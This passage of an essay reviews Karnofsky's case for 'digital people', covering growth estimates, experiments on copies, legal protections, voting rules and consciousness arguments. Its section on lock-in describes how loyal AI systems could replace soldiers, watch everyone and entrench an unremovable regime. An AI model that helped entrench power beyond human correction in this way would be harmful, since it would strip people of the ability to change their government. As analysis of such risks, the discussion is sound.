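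Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third, machines built on a molecular scale could copy themselves in days or weeks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
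| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | A few weeks | Labour and capital grow at the rate factories can duplicate their mass |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, return on robots | Under 6 months | Robots keep earning several times a human wage |
| Forethought, robot factories | About 1 year | Present physical technology, abundant AI |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | 1 to 2 years | Full automation, no other new technology |
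| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | About 2.5 years | Factories reproduce in 2 years |

Every estimate except Hanson's allows that human or AI planners might later find faster methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies have brains, digestion and moving parts, and can double their combined weight in less than a week. Physics therefore permits complicated machines to reproduce quickly, but people or digital people might not know how to build them. Until they did, a doubling time of one to three years seems a better guide than one of weeks.

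### Nine objections, with odds

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why growth might stay below 30% a year even after AI could do nearly all human work. They rated in words how likely each reason was to hold, and each rating stands for a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy, capital or some other input runs short | 10–33% |
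| Automation proceeds slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to align with its users' aims | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research becomes too difficult | 1–10% |
| Customers insist on human providers | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

Two of these would apply less to digital people than to AI. Someone who insists on a human therapist might accept an emulation of one. An emulation would also start with an ordinary person's values, although she might still refuse to do what the original person had planned.

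### When ideas get harder to find

The number of researchers in the advanced economies has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per head has grown at a constant rate. Davidson thinks the best explanation is that each improvement takes more research than the last. He notes that growth may therefore slow this century if population growth slows and no AI replaces the missing researchers. He considers stagnation highly plausible, alongside explosive growth.

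If new ideas were harder to find, the loop would take longer to speed up growth, but it would still do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse use *m* = 0.75 and 1−*f* = 2.4, also based on Bloom's work, which gives a ratio of 0.31. With these values in Karnofsky's example, total output in year 20 is about 3,350 units instead of 8 billion. The economy is then growing by 29% a year, up from 16% at the start, and the rate is still rising. Most of that growth comes from the copies themselves, since technology improves by only about 5% a year.

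This is also why Erdil and Besiroglu give the objection so little weight. Even if research produced no further gains, digital workers could still multiply as long as they were cheap enough to make.

### Tasks that won't speed up

The few things an economy does badly can limit its growth, even if it does most things very well. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in a 2018 paper on AI that it can keep growth modest even when almost everything is automated. Digital lawyers might write a million contracts a day for new houses, but if each house still needs a biological plumber, the number of plumbers limits the number of houses.

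Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise in such a case. Biological humans all move into the fraction *n* of tasks that only they can do, while digital workers do the rest in unlimited quantity. Output then rises by a factor of *n*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*), where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how poorly one task substitutes for another. The further *ρ* is below zero, the worse the bottleneck.

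| Tasks only biological humans can do | Increase in output if *ρ* = −1 | Increase in output if *ρ* = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 3-fold |

A one-time gain can still count as explosive growth if it comes quickly. An eightfold increase over eight years means growth of 30% a year, but over twenty years it means 11%. If people automate tasks at a steady pace, the growth comes late, because the last tasks they automate hold back everything else until then.

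Erdil and Besiroglu base their plausible range for *ρ* on studies of how easily American firms replace labour with capital. These suggest a value between −0.14 and −1.2, so they consider −2 pessimistic. But the studies measure small changes in today's economy. Nobody has observed how well one kind of work replaces another when one has become a thousand times more plentiful, so the objection deserves more weight than the published range for *ρ* suggests.

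The gain also depends on having an effectively unlimited number of digital workers. If they can do only nine times as much work on each task as humans do now, output can rise at most about tenfold, however many tasks they learn.

Research also has bottlenecks, because experiments take time and equipment. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's basic model, speeding up technological progress tenfold takes about 22 times as much research effort. If laboratories and other physical inputs account for 30% of research and don't grow, it takes about 80 times as much thinking. This extra requirement is modest because the researchers they have in mind are AI systems, whose numbers could grow far more than 80-fold.

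MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a much more pessimistic scenario from Phil Trammell, an economist who commented on their paper. A growing population of researchers might first divide up the work that can be done in parallel, then have less and less to do while they wait for experiments that must be run one after another. In his version, ten million times as much research effort raises the rate of technological progress from 1.5% a year to only about 20%. That is still thirteen times faster than now, but it ignores the fact that ideas tend to get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that including this makes the case for a tenfold speed-up less clear. They still think it more likely than not that AI researchers would produce a century of progress in a decade, partly because they could design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

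The disagreement is over how research divides up, and neither version rests on direct evidence about research workforces a million times larger than today's.

### Building time and permits

Erdil and Besiroglu add construction delays to their model by letting investment respond gradually to savings, and they describe the effect on growth as minor. The size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. If investment takes two years to get halfway to its new level, their equations imply that an economy that would otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year would grow at 19%, and one that would otherwise grow at 100% would grow at 44%. Delays therefore reduce fast growth more than slow growth. This is a particular problem for Hanson's estimate of a few weeks. He expects builders to respond by using modular units and less durable equipment, but this would help only if the whole supply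 chain did the same.

The fastest growth on record also falls short of explosive growth. China sustained about 10% a year while it caught up with richer countries, and its best single years reached about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that to 30% is a modest step for an economy where AI can help with construction. But China could copy technologies and factory designs that already existed elsewhere.

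Governments could also cap the number of copies, which would make labour a fixed input again and break the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would last for decades. They compare the restrictions to arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled out the workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans.

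Smuggling a digital person abroad wouldn't give the buyer an industrial base overnight, any more than smuggling a loom did, because digital people need hardware to run. Data centres and chip factories are large and easy to find, so regulators would have an easier target than eighteenth-century customs officers did. But one large country's refusal to join would be enough to undermine the regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a single country waived its permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

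### What can ten thousand years of data show?

The historical evidence for the loop comes from estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, found that a simple curve fits them well. On this curve, the growth rate keeps rising, and output reaches infinity in 2047. Nobody thinks output will become infinite, and Karnofsky takes the result to mean that growth would continue to accelerate until it ran into some natural limit.

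Few figures for the distant past come from records, so researchers have to infer the output of ancient economies from rough guesses about population and living standards. Ben Garfinkel and others have questioned both the data and how well gradual acceleration fits them. The same history also fits Hanson's picture of long eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. If that picture is right, something specific to farming and to industry may have caused the jumps, and a larger population need not cause another one.

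Recent history doesn't follow the curve either. In the data that Davidson cites, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had sped up by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% by about 1940. Defenders of the loop have a good explanation, which is that birth rates had fallen by then. But they are explaining the failure after the fact, and nobody has been able to test whether copying would bring the acceleration back.

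Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth of the past 150 years when forecasting the near future, because the data are better, and more to the long acceleration in growth when forecasting further ahead. In the fullest survey he could find, economists and other experts expected income per head to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90% chance that average annual growth would stay below 5%. The survey reminded them of growth in the twentieth century, but not of the longer history or of AI, and they rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

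Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their argument from cheap digital workers depends only on an ordinary model of production and a low enough price for those workers, and not on the ancient data. Those data do matter for Karnofsky's version, in which growth keeps accelerating, and for Hanson's second estimate.

### Land and sunlight

Growth has to stop eventually, but the economy could apparently grow a great deal first. Erdil and Besiroglu's lower estimate is that sunlight could support a thousandfold increase in energy use. If output needs energy in the same proportion as now, that is enough for 26 years of growth at 30% a year. There is also land to expand into, since buildings and other urban uses occupy only about 1.5% of the habitable area.

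At one doubling a month, the same room for growth would run out in ten months. For Hanson's era to last a year or two, computers and factories would have to become far more efficient during it, or industry would have to spread into space almost at once.

Materials could run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts with solar panels could increase the energy supply a hundredfold. With today's designs, this would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated deposits contain. They expect miners to learn to extract copper from poorer rock, or engineers to find a substitute.

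Energy also limits the speed of growth, as a later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can supply the energy to make new ones, even if everything else is free.

### Putting the odds together

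If the nine objections were independent, Erdil and Besiroglu's ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth. Their overall estimate is higher, at 33% to 66% by 2100, given AI that can do most or all jobs. They explain the difference by arguing that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. If a very large number of capable minds are good at getting around one obstacle, they will probably be good at getting around others. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They report that Davidson had tentatively put the chance at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

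These are judgements about models applied far outside the range of observed growth. The people who made them also weren't independent of Karnofsky. He prompted Davidson's report, Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, and the same foundation supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review. These ties are no reason to reject the argument, which anyone can check, but they make the agreement between the two estimates weaker evidence than it might seem.

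### Copying without robots

The Duplicator makes copies with bodies, so a copied engineer can also lay cable. Karnofsky's claim about the Duplicator therefore depends only on copying and enough raw materials. For digital people, the same claim also depends on robots, because digital people have no bodies to do physical work.

Karnofsky expects robots to do the physical work, but he says only that they could do all the mining and manufacturing "in principle". Without capable robots, physical work by biological humans remains a fixed input in the model, along with land. MacAskill and Moorhouse put manufacturing, mining and construction at about a quarter of world output. If half of that goes to workers, as it does in the UK, labour in these industries accounts for about 0.12 of world output, although some of it is office work. Adding farming, nursing, driving and cleaning could take the fixed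 share past 0.32, above which growth would slow down instead of accelerating.

Copying alone would still have large effects. Mathematics, software and design could advance as fast as the available computers allowed, and Forethought's tenfold rise in output requires only that human workers follow instructions from better-informed minds. If that rise took five years, the economy would grow by 58% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would then stop, or at least slow to the pace at which people could build machines to do their manual work.

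Present production is a poor guide to how soon those machines might arrive. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months. At that rate they would be making a billion a year by about 2033, but Epoch AI warns against relying on a trend that starts from so few robots. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, which already do much of the work in car factories, but production of these doubled only every eight years.

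## How would society and government change?

Karnofsky expects digital people to change more than the economy. He points out that computers keep getting faster and cheaper, while people don't seem to get much better at making friends, fighting addiction or finding happiness. He thinks the main reason is that researchers who study people can rarely make clean comparisons, which copying digital people would make possible.

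### One person, two lives

Suppose a woman wants to know whether meditation would make her happier. She could look at people who meditate, but they differ from other people in many other ways. Researchers deal with this by choosing at random who meditates, so that with enough participants the other differences roughly cancel out. If, hypothetically, meditation adds 2 points to scores on a well-being questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, a trial needs about 800 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. Even then, she learns only the average effect, which may be very different from the effect on her.

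A digital person could make two copies of herself, one of whom meditates for an hour a day for three years while the other spends that hour reading. Both start with the same memories, temperament and habits, so these can't explain any difference between them at the end. If the meditator is happier, the original can take up meditation too. Karnofsky suggests that she could then make all her later copies from a version of herself that had already benefited.

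Chance could still explain the difference. The reader might make a close friend whom the meditator never meets, and after three years that friendship could matter more than the meditation. Researchers couldn't separate the two causes with one pair of copies, but they could with ten meditators and ten readers, because the spread within each group shows how much copies diverge by chance. If that spread has a standard deviation of 1 point, an effect of 2 points would be easy to detect.

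To learn about people in general, researchers would need to copy many different people, since meditation might help some and harm others. Suppose its effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one pair of copies per volunteer, the trial needs about two dozen volunteers if copies drift by 1 point and about 120 if they drift by 5, both far fewer than 800.

As in today's trials, the meditator would still know that she was meditating, and might feel better only because she expected to. Running the copies fast would also distort the result. At 1,000 times human speed, three years would pass for them in 26 hours, but they could barely interact with friends who ran at human speed. Unless their friends ran fast too, the trial would measure the effect of meditation on people who are almost completely isolated.

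How widely the results apply depends on who makes up the population. If most digital people are copies of about 1,000 humans, as in Hanson's scenario, a study of one person is useful to millions of others who share her past. Hanson expects clans of copies to give their members life coaching through a voice in the head, based on statistics about similar copies. He adds that teams may develop their own cultures, which would make the advice less useful. Biological people could learn less from such studies, especially about anything that depends on an ageing body.

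Karnofsky also imagines paying New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago. Few people today would join a similar experiment if a coin toss decided where they lived. Any Chicago copy who regretted moving could choose to replace herself with another copy of the New York version. The experiment would show how Chicago affects a newcomer, but not what happens when a million New Yorkers arrive and rents and wages change.

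To test something like a new electoral law, researchers would have to copy a whole community. They could do this if the community were software, but comparing five copies of a town of 10,000 under the old law with five under the new one would mean running 100,000 people for years. At the invented price used earlier, $20,000 per person per year, that would cost $2 billion a year. The towns would also need an outside world to trade with, which nobody could copy. Karnofsky's claim is therefore much more convincing for habits, therapies and teaching methods than for economics or politics.

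### Can a copy leave the experiment?

Karnofsky says experiments on copies could lead to an enormous amount of abuse if the law didn't protect informed consent. In his FAQ's sample story, copies have rights and owe their creators nothing. A meditating copy could therefore give up after a month, whatever the original had promised.

Letting copies leave an experiment would protect them but make its results less reliable. If copies who hate meditation leave and those who enjoy it stay, the remaining meditators will look happier than the copies assigned to read, even if meditation does nothing on average. Researchers could reduce this problem by following up with the copies who left, or by choosing volunteers whose copies rarely leave, but such volunteers may be unusual people.

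Digital people could also face pressure to test themselves for bias. Karnofsky describes a test in which one copy of a person hears an argument from a man and another copy hears it from a woman, to find out whether the speaker's apparent gender affects that person's judgement. The same method works for race, wishful thinking and vanity. He notes that people who didn't want to know their biases might have to find out anyway, because others could ask how biased they were and expect clear data. An employer could take a refusal to be tested as a sign of bias.

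An experimenter who ignores consent could use copies to learn how to change people against their will. Hanson warned in 1994 that someone might quickly reshape a person's values by combining the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, with the ability to start again from the same saved state. He didn't advocate this, and suspected that human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked.

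### Whoever runs the server

Nobody can punch a digital person if the software that runs her surroundings never sends the signals that correspond to a punch. Karnofsky thinks the same control could free digital people from hunger, disease and debilitating pain, leaving computing power as their only material need. They could also do things that people can't do now, such as visiting dangerous places safely or changing their apparent race or gender.

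Software can't remove every kind of harm. A digital person could still lose her job, and a creditor could still threaten to stop paying for her server. Somebody also has to control the software, and that person would have more power over her than any jailer has over a prisoner. They could confine her to a room with no door. As Hanson noted, torture would leave no direct physical evidence on a digital mind. The person in control could also restore her from a copy saved before the torture, so she wouldn't remember it and couldn't report it.

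Karnofsky's example of bad regulation is a rule that lets server owners run whatever they want on their servers. People might force copies to work, experiment on them, or publish the files so that anyone with a server could do the same. The story in the *Digital People FAQ* includes legal protections against this. The table lists each protection and what it would take to enforce it, which the FAQ does not specify.

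| Protection | What enforcement would take |
| --- | --- |
| Full legal rights, so that neither her creator nor the server company owns her | Courts that accept her as a party, and a way for her to reach them |
| A prepaid, long-term server contract | Money held outside the company, a second company ready to take over, and a guaranteed speed |
| Full information about her situation, and ways to contact key people | A line to the outside that the owner can't cut or fake |
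| Surroundings that start with ample virtual food and water and no violence, plus some money | Inspection of the software before she first runs, and a bank outside the server |
| No significant change to her surroundings without her consent | A record of every change, and proof that she agreed freely |
| An end, if she asks for one | Proof that the request is hers, and deletion of her saved copies |

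The contract must guarantee a speed, because otherwise a company could keep its promise very cheaply by running her slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, 60 calendar years of service would give her about 22 subjective days.

Consent would be harder to prove. An owner who wants a digital person to agree to something could secretly make 1,000 copies of her, try a different argument on each, and use the most successful argument on her. She would hear only one conversation and, as far as she or any witness could tell, agree freely. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know about every copy of her, including those on other people's computers.

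Inspections to protect digital people would have to be continuous and mostly automatic. If a digital person runs at 1,000 times human speed, weekly inspections would leave her alone with the server's owner for 19 subjective years between visits. Temporary copies of police officers could do some of the inspecting without leaking what they saw, but an inspectorate with access to every server could abuse that access.

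Copying would make some legal work easier. Hanson suggests that archived copies could clarify what someone knew or intended. A court could question a copy of the accused archived on the morning of the crime, before she had time to invent a story. But courts would also have to decide which copies to punish when one of them commits a crime. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions the option of holding all of them responsible, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost across the family of copies.

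*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online critique of a later list of principles by Bostrom and Shulman, calls parts of the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed only some adapting. The objection is less serious for emulations, who would begin with ordinary human needs. It would matter more once people could merge or split, because a rule that requires a person's consent assumes that it is clear who that person is.

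### When voters can be copied

Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed. They would then probably decide what life is like for biological people.

Elections in which each person has one vote would break down if digital people could copy themselves. Suppose one side is losing by 100,000 votes, and running a digital person costs $20,000 a year, or about $2.30 an hour. A digital supporter of the losing side could make 100,001 copies of himself, run each for an hour so it can vote, and then end them, all for about $230,000. People can't win elections this way by having children, because a child takes 18 years to reach voting age and may then support the other party.

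Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that society would limit reproduction if humans could reproduce as easily as software, for example by pouring garden waste into a machine that made a baby every few minutes. Society could require parents to deposit enough money for each child's needs or issue a fixed number of permits.

Karnofsky's prepaid server contract works like such a deposit. At $1.2 million per 60-year contract, 100,001 copies would cost about $120 billion, which would deter nearly everyone from buying an election. Permits could stop it entirely, but whoever issued them would be choosing the future electorate.

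Even with a deposit, digital people could still become a majority through ordinary growth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle them to control taxes, benefits and the system of property rights. If every digital person had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the payment could fall below what a biological human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might pay for a year of life for a digital person rather than a day for a human.

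Some proposals change the weight of each vote. In the paraphrase on his book's website, Hanson says that one vote per em "works badly" but voting weighted by speed seems feasible. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. The table applies these rules to an imaginary country with 10 million biological citizens and 100 million digital people, all copied from 1,000 humans who have died.

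| Rule | Digital people's share of the vote | Can you gain votes by splitting your hardware among more copies? | Can you gain votes by buying more hardware? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, one vote | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Votes weighted by speed, everyone at human speed | 91% | No | Yes |
| Votes weighted by speed, digital people at 1,000 times human speed | 99.99% | No | Yes |
| Copies share the original's vote | 0.01% | No | No |

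Weighting votes by speed removes the advantage of making many slow copies, because 1,000 people at human speed have as many votes as one person at 1,000 times that speed. One rationale is that the faster person lives through 4,000 subjective years of a four-year term. But speed costs money, so political power would follow wealth. And because people can change speed whenever they like, officials would have to track everyone's speed over the whole term, which Hanson accepts requires intrusive monitoring.

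Sharing votes prevents anyone from gaining power by making copies, but in this country it leaves 100 million people with 1,000 votes between them. Two copies of the same lawyer may disagree about almost everything after fifty years of separate lives, yet each would have a hundred-thousandth of a vote. The rule would also have to cover digital people who aren't copies. In Karnofsky's story, a couple can have a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs. Giving the child a full vote would create a new way for families to multiply votes, but denying her one would leave her with fewer rights than a biological child.

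A population that did most of the work and had almost no say might not accept that arrangement for long. Hanson argued in 1994 that the best way to keep the peace was to integrate uploads as fully as possible. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart, such as slaves and ethnic minorities. He therefore advised against taxing uploads especially heavily, treating them as property, or banishing them to space.

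He also expected large families of copies to find obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. Combined with this, a limit on how many seats any family may hold could give digital people real influence without letting the largest family win every vote. The limit would still be arbitrary, and families might form coalitions to get around it. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

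Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for biological humans with the same powers. They base the test on two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which say that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, neither the material they run on nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. A rule that splits votes among copies can pass because it would apply equally to biological people who walked out of the Duplicator, while a rule that denied emulations a vote because they run on chips would fail.

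The test doesn't settle who should get the resources. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", who gain far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. Because digital minds could make the world so rich, they think the third option might be at least 90% as good for humans as getting everything, and about 99.99% as good for total welfare as giving super-beneficiaries everything.

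*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects to their definition of a super-beneficiary. It argues that they conflate two ways of outweighing humans, because they define a super-beneficiary as an individual with unusually strong claims but expect such beings partly because digital minds will be numerous. The distinction matters for politics because a million copies of an emulation with ordinary needs could easily outvote a town, even though having that many copies doesn't make her a super-beneficiary.

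Once digital people are in the majority, humans have no obvious way to enforce the split. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. They admit that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure her consent, as many people would think if parents did it to their children. They reply that the designer of a new mind has to give it some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. That reply doesn't work for an emulation, who starts with the preferences of the person scanned.

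### Could a government last for ever?

Lock-in would make any of these arrangements very hard to reverse. In Karnofsky's hypothetical example, a community of digital people has its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. Its leader then rewrites the software that runs the citizens' world so that nobody can remove him. If someone is about to do so, the software blocks the action or resets the whole community to an earlier state.

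A digital dictator and his citizens would never have to age or die, and their surroundings would never have to wear out. People outside could still hack or destroy the server, but by then it might be light years from anyone who cared enough to do so. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, though he notes that the same tools could guarantee that no dictator ever took power.

A reset may not be enough to keep order. If the program restores the community to its state last January, the same people will have the same grievances and may rebel again by December. To avoid repeated resets, the leader would also have to change something else.

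In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky concedes that his first account was "pretty hand-wavy". He says past rulers couldn't make their regimes permanent because they died and couldn't monitor everyone, new generations replaced their subjects, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Many modern governments also seek change because they want to improve things. He thinks technology could weaken all these sources of change, and that digital people are the extreme case because whoever controls their server can observe everything they do.

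Death may matter less than his list suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023; first dated 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be right if other people usually remove dictators before old age does, while a party that outlives its leaders changes course when they die. Coups and invasions would still threaten an immortal ruler.

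*AGI and Lock-in* argues in three steps that an institution could deal with such threats for millions of years or longer. "AGI" here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

- Preserve the institution's values exactly. It could store them as whole minds, either emulations or AI systems, and keep several copies of the data. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million.
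- Keep acting on those values. A mind that learns may change its goals, so for an important decision the institution could start a fresh copy from the original file, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers.
- Stop anyone from interfering. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise join a coup, and could watch everyone else. Copies of everything important, spread around the world, would protect it from local disasters.

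Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

They also prefer newly designed AI to emulations for the job. Copies of one person would each care about their own happiness and might come into conflict, and human values drift for many reasons. An emulated ruler would also grow inflexible with age. By Hanson's estimate, a ruler running at 1,000 times human speed would have to hand over to a younger copy of himself within months.

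Karnofsky argues that a society without lock-in has repeated chances to adopt it and may never go back once it does. If the chance of adopting it is 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. This assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if the yearly chance did become permanently tiny, the society would already have stabilised itself in at least one respect.

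### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson expects a world in which competition quickly eliminates less productive people, firms and practices. The era of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. He thinks even an em who retires to run very slowly can't count on a long life, because the civilisation around her is unstable. In his 1994 essay, selection favours the copies who earn the most to spend on further copies. This process may produce predictable values without any ruler choosing them.

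Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than now, because they could run faster than their subjects and fill positions of trust with copies of themselves. They could also reassure suspicious citizens without revealing secrets. Copies of the citizen and the ruler would enter a sealed "safe", where the citizen's copy would see the evidence, and only a yes or no would come out. These advantages would help a ruler inside his own territory but wouldn't stop a more productive neighbour.

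Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He reports that a critique on Overcoming Bias made this point against him, and he describes the future it pictures as one where beings work almost constantly just to survive. He gives three ways military competition might end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead, the major powers could divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

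So the disagreement is about whether one power, or a binding agreement among all the powers, can end outside competition. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Riedel that explicitly requires a single highest decision-maker whose values don't change. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, while Hanson starts from competitive markets. Neither side has to accept the other's assumption as a forecast.

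Hanson's growth rates give some support to lock-in. If the economy doubles every month, a country that starts six months before its rivals is 64 times their size by the time they start, and it keeps that advantage if everyone then grows at the same rate. The lead would disappear only if its technology leaked, its rivals grew faster, or it traded with them so freely that they shared in its growth. Hanson also expects a few large cities to dominate the em economy, which would give a would-be ruler fewer places to conquer.

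Hanson's forecast that the era would last only a year or two is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. People running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 2,000 subjective years in two calendar years, which is plenty of time for one of them to take power. That ruler could then forbid the research that would end the era, so the forecast already assumes that nobody takes power. But if Hanson is right about the length, the protection by distance that Karnofsky describes would come too late, because the nearest other star is more than four light years away and nobody could reach it before the era ended.

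## Does the argument need digital people to be conscious?

Much of Karnofsky's argument would hold even if digital people were not conscious. Being conscious here means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burned hand. The *Digital People FAQ* considers duplicates of humans who act exactly as the originals would but have no experiences. Karnofsky thinks they would be just as productive, and that studying them would still teach researchers about human nature. They would also believe they were conscious, as the originals do, so they might still settle space and lock in the values they cared about. Their numbers would still make them politically dominant.

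He thinks the stakes would be lower if digital people weren't conscious, since huge numbers of virtual lives wouldn't matter in themselves. The table applies his division to the effects he claims.

| Claimed effect | If digital people act like us but feel nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Faster growth and lower wages | Unchanged |
| Better knowledge of human behaviour | Mostly unchanged |
| Political dominance and lock-in | Still possible, but only biological people could suffer or benefit |
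| Lives free of disease and violence | No benefit to the digital people themselves |
| Torture and forced labour on private servers | No victims |
| Enormous populations in space | No value in themselves |

Social science would lose little if digital people were not conscious, because a copy's behaviour would still predict the original's. In the meditation trial, a copy who felt nothing would fill in the questionnaire just as the original would after three years of practice. Since the original does have feelings, the copy's answers would indicate how meditation would make her feel.

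Votes and legal rights depend on whether people believe digital people are conscious. If people are wrong about this, a parliament might protect beings who feel nothing or allow experiments on beings who suffer.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious, and supports this with two thought experiments. In one, someone replaces a neuron in his brain with an electronic device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so his behaviour doesn't change. They then replace the other neurons one by one until only devices are left. He never remarks that his thoughts are growing dimmer, because that would be a change in behaviour. Finally, they take the devices out of his head and feed them the same signals directly, which makes the devices a simulation of his brain running on a computer.

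The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which credits several earlier writers with similar cases. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers imagines that chips replace his neurons while he watches a basketball game with players in bright red and yellow. If the all-silicon system at the end feels nothing, his experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded.

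If his experience stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, switched off everything he felt. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that. If it faded, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink while exclaiming about the bright red uniforms. Joe is conscious and rational, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers considers this so implausible that he concludes the experience never faded. He says this is a plausibility argument rather than a proof.

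The weak step is from unchanged behaviour to unchanged experience. Joe's words stay the same by design, but it follows that his experience does too only if a conscious, rational person can't be so badly mistaken about what he feels. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, Joe's would change as the chips went in, whether or not he noticed.

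Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to a companion argument, in which a person is switched back and forth between part of his brain and a silicon duplicate of it. He thinks introspection could easily miss a real difference if the signals from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same. People do overlook changes in what they see, but they can usually find them once somebody points them out. Joe could never find the change in his experience even then, which is a reason to side with Chalmers.

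Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a reply that doesn't require Joe to be mistaken. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but whether it is running in a brain becomes less and less clear. There is no exact point at which it stops running in a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs a man must lose to be bald. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe sees bright red. He definitely doesn't see pale pink, because that would be a different pattern. So no single replacement ends his experience, and he has no faded experience to be wrong about. This reply assumes that conscious activity is spread across the brain in the right way and that being conscious has borderline cases. Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial.

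### The copy who insists

In Karnofsky's other thought experiment, he asks a detailed simulation of himself whether it is conscious, and it says yes. He then proves to the copy that it is running on a computer. The copy still says yes, as he would if someone proved the same thing to him. Karnofsky asks what rational basis he could have for disagreeing with a reasoner who works just as he does and has all the same facts.

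One answer is that the copy may not have all the same facts as Karnofsky. If he knows he is conscious because he feels pain, and the copy feels none, then it lacks the fact he relies on. It would still say it is conscious, because by assumption it behaves as he does.

Karnofsky responds that consciousness, whatever else it is, must be what causes people to say they are conscious. The same information processing causes the copy to say the same thing, so he thinks the copy has as much reason as he does to believe it is conscious. This makes it odd to suppose that neurons have an extra ingredient that has no effect on what people say about their experience. But in humans the processing always happens in living tissue, so what people say can't show whether experience would survive without that tissue.

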